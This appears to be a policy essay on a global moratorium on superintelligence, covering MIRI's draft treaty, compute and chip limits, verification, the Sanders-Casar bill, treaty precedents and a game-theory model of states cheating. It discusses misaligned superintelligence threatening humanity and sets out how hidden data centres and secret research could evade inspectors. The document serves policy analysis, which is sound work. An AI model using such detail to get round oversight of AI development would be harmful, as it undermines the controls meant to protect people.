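How much this matters depends on how hard alignment is. If a pessimist puts the chance of takeover at 90% and thinks two extra years of research would cut it by a tenth, it falls only to 81%, and the risk to the biosphere falls from 77% to 69%. Someone who starts at 15% and thinks two years could halve it would get a much larger proportional reduction from the same delay. The argument for a ban is therefore strongest for people who think alignment may take decades, and Miotti's side can fairly say that nobody has shown it will take less.

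Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose great benefits. He believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

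In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that careless developers can make the risk much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he says Amodei asserts without argument that competent work and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. He also thinks a company racing to be the most responsible developer of superintelligence still draws others into the race. His first objection has force because the evidence that careful work helps comes almost entirely from systems too weak to take over.

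Supporters and opponents of a ban are closer than they sound if limits end at a milestone rather than on a date. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would stay below a limit until they could monitor AI to an agreed standard. If they never could, the limit would work like a ban on anything more capable. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But a company that had agreed to such a limit voluntarily could abandon it, and would have the strongest reason to do so when a rival seemed about to pass it.

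## What would an enforced global moratorium forbid, and how would it be checked?

A moratorium would bind every developer in every country, so a company keeping to a limit would not have to fear that a rival abroad was about to exceed it. The most detailed plan for one is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It contains fifteen draft treaty articles, the reasons and precedents for each, and appendices on how governments would find the world's AI chips.

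A moratorium would lower the chance that anyone builds superintelligence. If nobody does before 2100, misaligned superintelligence can't destroy the biosphere this century, however hard alignment turns out to be. Scher and colleagues wrote the draft mainly to prevent human extinction, although Article I also cites the safety of "all life on Earth" as a reason to keep AI chips from countries that don't join.

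The draft by Scher and colleagues defines a superintelligence as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can tell before training a model whether it will have that ability, so a ban on superintelligence alone would be very hard to enforce, because a company could always say that its next model would fall short. The draft therefore bans things that inspectors can measure or at least look for, mainly large training runs and unmonitored collections of chips. It also restricts research that would let developers get around those bans. Anyone who breaks the limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose.

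### Who would run it

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and the Council could act only if both agreed. A technical body under it would approve training runs, keep a register of chips and propose changes to the limits. Its director could change a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because most of the leading AI developers are there. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, some other country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but other governments might not accept it as a signatory. It isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either,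 but it accepts nuclear inspections under a separate arrangement, and the draft suggests a similar one for AI.

### How large a training run could be

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in training is the usual measure of a run's size. The draft has these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
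| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| Further training of a model that existed before the agreement | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |

In the middle band, a developer would have to show the technical body its code and data before starting a training run. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

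These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by then 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a level at which they didn't expect models trained with the methods of the time to be dangerous, and left a margin because nobody knows at what level models become dangerous. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty also set limits below what already existed, and required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

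Other plans allow much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares several. One by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP. Andrea Miotti's group and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, both set it at 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's figure. A limit of 10²⁷ would have allowed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, since most of them took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

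Older models have a separate limit because people have already downloaded many of them, and no government could get every copy back. The limit could still prevent large upgrades. The draft also counts reinforcement learning as training, so companies couldn't escape its limits by moving their effort there from pretraining. This answers part of Kaplan's objection to perplexity as a speed limit.

### Why chips are the point of control

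AI chips are easier to control than programs, which anyone can copy, or training runs, which can't be seen from outside. The chips are expensive, specialised objects that inspectors can count. Developers need thousands of them to train a leading model, and very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, and three companies make most of the special memory they use. Scher and colleagues note that China is building its own supply chain, but they still think governments could monitor production.

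The draft measures computing power in units of one H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI training. Owners could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents anywhere. Any larger group of chips, whether in one building or linked to work together, would have to be in a facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that developers use for training, and a well-run project keeps it busy about half the time. That gives 10¹⁵ a second, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ for 16 chips. The time needed to reach each limit is then

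10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁵ seconds, or about a week

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

The limit on chips makes the limits on training enforceable without inspecting every office. The owner of the largest legal unmonitored cluster could break the reporting rule in a week, but models of that size have so far been harmless. Reaching the banned level would take that owner two years of continuous running. Ten owners who secretly pooled their clusters could do it in about 73 days, so the draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, however far apart they are, and prohibits research that would make pooling easier.

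Larger clusters are much faster. The table's 10²⁶ FLOP column extends the same calculation to a run larger than most of Anthropic's in 2026, and the last column gives the draft's timetable for finding clusters of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁶ | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 1 |
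| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

A training run on 10,000 chips at a hidden site could exceed the ban's computing limit in little more than a day. Inspectors would be very unlikely to catch such a run in progress, so they would have to find the site before anyone used it.

### Finding the chips that already exist

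Governments would start with the largest data centres, which are easy to find and hold most of the chips. Owners would have to report their clusters. Police could compare the reports with sales records, question the technicians who build data centres, and pose as buyers to catch smugglers. Large sites could stay in place and remain privately owned. Owners of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them to a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

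The timetable looks optimistic for small clusters. Article V gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, but in the appendix, Scher and colleagues expect the smallest clusters to take two years. They also admit that finding clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult.

Governments would find it even harder to check each other, because they can't send police abroad. They would rely on satellites, electricity records, spies and whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a data centre would have to be for outsiders to probably miss it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs rows of cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of chiller found on hotels and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in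 a 12-metre shipping container.

In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this one study, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they think nobody could fully rule out a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips if its owner were actively hiding it.

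Sales records can help trace AI chips, but not all of them. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. Many of those probably belong to ordinary small owners, but 1% of them in one place would be enough for the 10,000-chip site in the table.

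The draft therefore looks fairly strong against companies and criminals, whose own governments would be looking for them, and weaker against a government that cheats. Its main tool against a cheating government is the challenge inspection, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 a year. But every challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Blocking one would look very suspicious, and both countries would keep spying on each other. Still, this seems a serious flaw in a plan meant mainly to let these two countries trust each other's compliance.

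New chips are a simpler problem. Inspectors would follow each one from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making them. The Council could also cap yearly production, so that no country built up enough chips to race ahead after leaving the agreement.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell training from *inference*, which is running a finished model. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange much more data than inference did, so inspectors could hinder training by allowing only slow connections between chips. They could also watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras, measure their power use, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If inspectors still weren't confident enough, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

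Owners could probably defeat monitoring software on current chips, so inspectors would need physical access at first. Scher and colleagues think chips that could resist tampering by a capable state might take two to five years to develop. In *Part III* of a series on such chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a guard processor that would sit in a sealed case with the AI chip and enforce agreed rules. Two countries that didn't trust each other could each supply a guard processor, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed.

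Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in a thousand and a factory had secretly included 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. For 10,000 it would be over 99.99%, so random checks work best against the large clusters that matter most.

Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring of known chips and tracking of new ones would keep working even if the limits had to be much lower, because in the worst case governments could cut the power or halt production. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

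### Which AI people could still use

People could keep using the chatbots and coding agents that existed when the agreement began, since the draft allows inference on existing models. Developers could train small models freely, and the draft encourages work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. Members could trade AI chips with one another. People would lose the improvements that larger and better-trained general models would have brought.

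This freedom depends on when the agreement starts. In a later paper, *The Closing Window* (2026), MIRI's Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, points out that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a model is itself dangerous, or can do the research needed to build a dangerous one, limits on training are no longer enough. Inspectors would have to check what people were doing with it, even on very small clusters. Even if the model were deleted, nobody knows how to prove to a rival that no copy remains. The weights of the largest open models, the numbers that make up the network, take up only about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

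Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models weren't yet capable enough for this to be a problem. That judgement looks weaker in late 2026, given METR's evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, although the models still mainly assist human researchers there. A moratorium starting now might have to restrict the most capable existing models as well as new ones, which would make it more expensive and intrusive than the version MIRI described.

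In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of one research group propose a "hardwired pause" that could last a decade or more. Factories would stop making chips that can train models and make only chips for inference, including some with an approved model built permanently into the circuits. This would remove much of the need to monitor what each chip was doing, but the full effect would take years because older chips would go out of use gradually. Governments would still have to monitor those chips in the meantime.

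### Why research would need limits too

A fixed compute limit becomes more permissive as better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. At the threefold rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴, the level of the ban, after about four years. After about eight years it would take 10²², which anyone with 16 H100s could reach in a week. At the sixtyfold rate, it would take 10²⁴ FLOP after about one year and 10²² after a little over two.

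Progress can also come in jumps. Researchers have estimated that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Governments could lower the limits, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do that and think it would be wrong to try.

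They therefore want to restrict research itself, though they concede that this is normally a bad idea. The restrictions would cover better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered computers, and improvements in AI chips. Chips are included partly because more efficient ones would let a hidden data centre use less electricity. Governments would have to stop anyone from doing, funding, publishing or teaching research on the most dangerous topics, and would allow some other research under monitoring.

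Checking a ban on AI research is much harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview them, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. But tens of thousands of people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

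The draft would also check approved training runs for signs of secret research, since a model that was surprisingly capable for its size would suggest that somebody had found a better method. There is also a precedent for a gentler approach, as an international centre in the 1990s gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

Large secret projects would probably attract attention because they need many people and chips. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers, working on a different approach to AI, might go unnoticed. Barnett adds that limits on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research. The research rules would therefore probably slow progress without stopping it. The size of that slowdown, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave open, would largely determine how long the limits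 on chips kept working.

### What would happen to a country that broke the rules

A member that suspected another of a violation would first ask for an explanation. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If that failed, members could impose trade sanctions, freeze assets or refuse visas, and could appeal to the UN Security Council.

As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions" against it, even if that country had not joined. The member could sabotage the project by hacking, seize chips or bomb data centres. It would have to publish its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it could not use the action to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate action, and the Council would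 review it afterwards.

This resembles the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed, with agreed rules for when a state may use it. The rules might reduce the danger of misunderstanding. But a review held after the bombing gives the attacked country little protection, particularly since the United States and China could each veto a Council resolution condemning its own actions. It is also unclear whether any government would carry out such a threat against a nuclear power.

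### How a moratorium would end

The draft has no end date, but members would review the agreement every three years. Scher and colleagues suggest that members might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving the problems they tackled and agreed that their methods would work for superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored AI project might be further conditions. Scher and colleagues don't say how anyone would measure these conditions, and they expect the halt might last decades.

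A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues have North Korea in mind, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) compares ways of relaxing or ending such an agreement. He judges each by whether it would reflect the real danger, how easily countries could verify it, how much freedom it would leave them, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent.

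| Way of ending | Reflects the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves countries free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress on safety, including expert consensus | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

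Lifting a moratorium by expert consensus would fit its purpose best, but somebody would have to decide what to ask the experts. Governments might also weigh the risks differently, for example by worrying more about unemployment. A fixed term is simple, but companies that expected it to lapse could spend the time preparing to race. Withdrawal clauses can cause disputes, and many countries still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

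Finke recommends a combination: a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the countries couldn't agree on conditions by then, they could extend it by two years or let it end. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew which measures they would need. But Finke's version would restrict AI from the start and postpone only the decision about how to lift the restrictions.

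He would also let a country withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a non-member rapidly catching up. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so the notice would give members time to respond. He would leave the clause out if no non-member had a realistic chance of building advanced AI.

Finke's plan is probably easier to sign than MIRI's, but it is riskier if alignment turns out to be hard. MIRI's draft keeps its limits in place unless the US and China agree to relax them, whereas Finke's moratorium could end after five years without an agreement to extend it, even if alignment remained unsolved. A superpower could also withdraw from Finke's treaty with its data centres intact, and with 100,000 H100s it could then complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 12 days. Finke's short notice period for withdrawal makes more sense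 than it would under MIRI's rules, because he assumes that members can't disable one another's chips.

The best-known public call for a ban is much shorter. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". It has more than 71,000 signatures. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the first signatories also included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

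The statement has no compute limit, inspections or penalties, so people who disagree about all of these can sign it. Its condition about public support goes beyond MIRI's list of mostly technical safeguards. It also does not specify who would decide whether the consensus was broad enough, a problem Finke also finds with any panel of experts. Like MIRI's draft, though, it would keep the ban for as long as people disagreed.

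## Could states agree to a moratorium and keep to it?

MIRI's draft agreement would need the United States and China to sign first, and at the end of 2026 neither government supports a ban. Some politicians do, but they have got no further than two American bills, which would apply only inside the United States.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version, H.R. 10538, went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Neither bill has left committee.

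The Act would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as AI that either exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second definition closely follows the one in MIRI's draft. The first is broad enough to include a system that beats people in 60% of fields but does very badly in the rest. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader still, covering AI that only matched people across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so.

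The Act would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft bans training. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year. The pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI.

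MIRI and the Future of Life Institute would lift the bans they propose once alignment had made enough progress, but the end of this pause would depend partly on hiring. A president who disliked the new department might leave its posts empty, which would prolong a pause he probably also disliked. A president who wanted to end the pause could quickly appoint people who would write lenient rules. The ban on superintelligence would remain in either case.

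People who recklessly broke certain provisions of the bill could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit the intellectual property involved, and the department could order a dangerous system taken offline or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

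Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group whose head had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

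Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so this one will have to be reintroduced. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders intends to revive it in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Democratic control improves its chances of a hearing, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

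### Would it ban AI that people already use?

Besides superintelligence, the Act would ban any system with at least one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", of which there are six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system able to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, for example, or to hack into computers.

Del Schlangen argued in the libertarian magazine Reason in November that this would outlaw systems already in use. The sponsors wrote in their own press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen wrote that people might argue about whether the doubling METR estimated at Anthropic counts as great acceleration, but that the word "automate" has no such qualification. The text mentions recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI, only once and never defines it.

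Casar might accept much of this. In the press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to replace humans in developing new AI. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a weakened version of its model. In *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he told Roll Call that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

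This answers the charge that the bill reaches too far by accident, but it doesn't make the boundary any clearer. AI research consists largely of writing software, so a model that writes good software can help with it. Removing one ability and keeping the other may be impossible, and the ban could cover the coding agents that many companies now depend on. Still, the sponsors have good reason to include a rule of this kind, because better algorithms will let developers build dangerous models below any fixed limit on computing.

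Schlangen also objects that the prison terms cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Hardly anyone intends to build AI that people can't control, so a law that punished only intentional violations would almost never apply to the danger the sponsors fear. But recklessness is a harsh standard when engineers can't tell whether their work is legal. The objection would be much weaker if the department published tests for each characteristic before anyone could be prosecuted.

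Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would address only recursive self-improvement, and thinks some Republicans might support it. It would still need the definition that the current bill lacks.

### Governments and voters

In September, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. He may not have meant what Sanders means by the word. A week later he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. A treaty banning superintelligence would need an unusually careful definition, because the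 American government now uses nearly the same term for AI in general, including chatbots.

Trump's administration prefers voluntary commitments. In June it set up a process through which developers could share models with the government before release. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, internal checks on those controls, outside auditors, and a board committee at each company to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord has no penalties, as Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* points out, though it leaves room for regulation later.

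China has been friendlier to international coordination, but it has not offered to halt AI development. It signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, warned that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. China's view of a halt is hard to guess, because a halt would stop American companies from pulling further ahead but would also preserve their lead.

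In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward a bill in September 2026. Backbench bills rarely become law without the government's help, and most of the leading developers are outside Britain. A year earlier, during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. That deadline is weeks away, and no agreement is in sight.

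In the United States, a ban appears to have much more support in opinion polls than in politics. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever, while 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. Gallup found in the same year that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety even if these slowed development. Respondents could agree with such statements without giving anything up, and in neither poll were they asked to forgo the next version of a product they used.

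In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Public pressure for a halt is therefore likely to come mainly from the United States, and the Chinese government has less need than the American government to respond to such pressure.

### What happened to earlier bans

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the precedent advocates mention most. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. International inspectors can check compliance because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, unusual plants. But at first they mostly visited sites that governments had declared. Iraq, a member, spent most of the 1980s secretly trying to enrich uranium, and the full extent came out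 only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. North Korea also cheated before it left the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

Like enriched uranium, AI chips can be made in only a few factories and are hard to hide in large numbers, which would make a moratorium easier to enforce. But trained models, unlike uranium, can be copied. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, so the United States and the Soviet Union were asking other countries to forgo weapons they had themselves, whereas a moratorium would require the leading powers to restrict their own work.

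Great powers have occasionally agreed to give up weapons and then done it. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's bases. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of having built a forbidden missile. Both sides knew exactly what they were giving up and kept thousands of other warheads, whereas states that gave up superintelligence would not know exactly what they were forgoing and would have no stock of it to fall back on.

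The Biological Weapons Convention is a much worse precedent. It has banned the development and possession of biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary states, greatly expanded its weapons programme after signing. It hid much of the work within Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of staff. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments had strong suspicions but got a detailed account only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia admitted the programme in 1992.

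This is the closest parallel to the part of MIRI's draft that restricts research, because weapons laboratories look much like vaccine laboratories, and research into better algorithms looks much like ordinary computer science. It also weakens the argument that large secret projects would be discovered, since tens of thousands of people kept this one from becoming public for over a decade. A secret data centre would be easier to find than a secret laboratory because it needs far more electricity and a supply of traceable chips. A few hundred researchers designing more efficient training methods would need much less of either.

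The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most successful of these agreements. Every member of the UN has joined, and production of the chemicals has fallen by about 99%. Countries report what they make, and scientists can check the total by measuring the air. That is how researchers discovered in 2018 that somebody was again producing CFC-11, a banned gas used in insulating foam. They traced much of it to eastern China, and after the government cracked down, emissions fell quickly.

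| Agreement | What outsiders could check | Best-known violation | Roughly how long it took to expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Uranium, plutonium and declared sites | Iraq's secret enrichment | 9 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Almost nothing | The Soviet programme | 14 years |
| Montreal Protocol | Reported production, and the air itself | New CFC-11, largely from China | 5 years |

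The Montreal Protocol worked partly because industry found substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals at a tolerable price. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. Trade restrictions could work for AI too, since nearly everyone depends on a handful of chip suppliers. But secret training runs can't be detected in the atmosphere, as banned chemicals can, and countries have no substitute for the advantage of being ahead of a rival in AI.

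The times in the last column may be the most worrying. A factory that cheated on CFC-11 gained slightly cheaper foam, so five years of cheating did limited harm and the agreement survived. A large hidden data centre could finish a forbidden training run in less than two weeks. Unless inspectors found the chips before anyone used them, they would have to be hundreds of times faster than the people who caught these three violations.

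### When cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie describe the incentives with a simple model of two rival powers that have already signed an agreement. Each can keep to it or secretly cheat. If one cheats and the other finds out, both abandon the agreement and race. The model gives a value of 1 to life under the agreement, and 0 to losing the race or to a catastrophe that ruins both sides. It then needs three numbers:

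- V, the value of winning the race, compared with keeping the agreement
- d, the chance that a race ends in catastrophe
- w, the chance that the side that cheated first wins, if there is no catastrophe

Cheating is then worth V × (1 − d) × w on average, and neither side gains by it as long as

V × (1 − d) × w < 1

Verification matters because it affects w. If the other side notices cheating immediately, both sides start the race almost level and w is close to 50%. If cheating stays hidden for a year, w might be close to 100%.

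Aarne and Petrie suppose that winning is worth 1.5 and that a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Cheating would then be worthwhile only for a government with at least a 74% chance of winning, and they think inspectors using tamper-resistant chips could probably detect violations fast enough to keep a cheater's chance below that.

Suppose instead that a government values winning at 2, with the same 10% risk. If its rival would notice cheating at once, cheating is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the government keeps to the agreement. If it can hide a large data centre, raising its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, cheating is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.26, and the agreement fails. If an accident then convinced the government that a race carried a 40% risk, the value of cheating would fall to 2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.84, and it would keep to the agreement again even though it could still hide the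 data centre.

The table gives the chance of winning above which cheating pays.

| Value of winning (V) | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 25% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 89% | Never pays |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 67% | Never pays |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 44% | 67% |

In the first three columns of the bottom row, even instant detection would not be enough, because a 50% chance of winning already makes cheating worthwhile. The model also implies that cheating never pays, however good the chance of winning, when the risk d is greater than 1 − 1/V, which is 33%, 50% and 67% for the three rows. Aarne and Petrie give this condition as d greater than 1/V, but that doesn't follow from their own inequality. With V at 3 and a 35% risk, their condition implies that cheating would never pay, yet a cheater with a 70% chance of winning would expect 3 × 0.65 × 0.7, or about 1.37,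 compared with 1 for complying.

Whether a government would keep to a moratorium depends on what it believes V and d to be. Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins suggests he thinks V is large, and his policy suggests he thinks d is small. A government with those beliefs probably would not sign an agreement, and would not keep to one even with excellent inspectors. Someone with Yudkowsky's beliefs would never cheat, because they would expect a race to almost certainly kill the winner too.

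The model is probably too optimistic in two respects. It treats losing the race as no better than extinction, which makes cheating look riskier than it might to a government. If losing were worth 0.5, then with V at 1.5, d at 10% and w at 60%, the value of cheating would rise from 0.81 to 0.99, and the agreement would barely hold. The model also treats the two sides as equals. American companies are six or seven months ahead, so the United States might have a 65% or 70% chance of winning even if China noticed the American cheating at once. China would have reason to worry about that before signing.

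The same numbers can also support two outcomes. Each side does best by complying if it expects the other to comply, and by racing if it expects the other to race. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. An agreement could therefore be very hard to reach even if it would be stable once it existed.

Aarne and Petrie see a risk even in chips that enforce the agreed rules themselves, which would seem to remove the temptation to cheat. A state that found a way round the rules would race while its rival's chips stayed locked, so it would have a better chance of winning than under an agreement that relied on inspection alone. If the chips are only monitored, the rival can respond at once, but both sides then have huge numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a very fast race.

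Their proposed remedy for outdated rules has a similar weakness. Each version of the rules would expire, perhaps after a month at first, and a chip without a new version would lock. One power could then disable everyone's chips by refusing to sign an update, so any single power might be allowed to extend the old version. But that power could approve stricter rules in public while secretly extending the looser ones for some of its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures, or making the signing devices reject conflicting versions.

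### What would make an agreement more likely

A serious accident is the most plausible way to convince governments that the risk is high, though one bad enough to do so might also be too bad to recover from. The Hugging Face attack seems to have moved company heads and some members of Congress more than it moved either government. Aarne and Petrie suggest that after a worse incident, states that agreed there was a danger but disagreed about its size might ban all computing above a moderate threshold, then add exceptions for work known to be safe.

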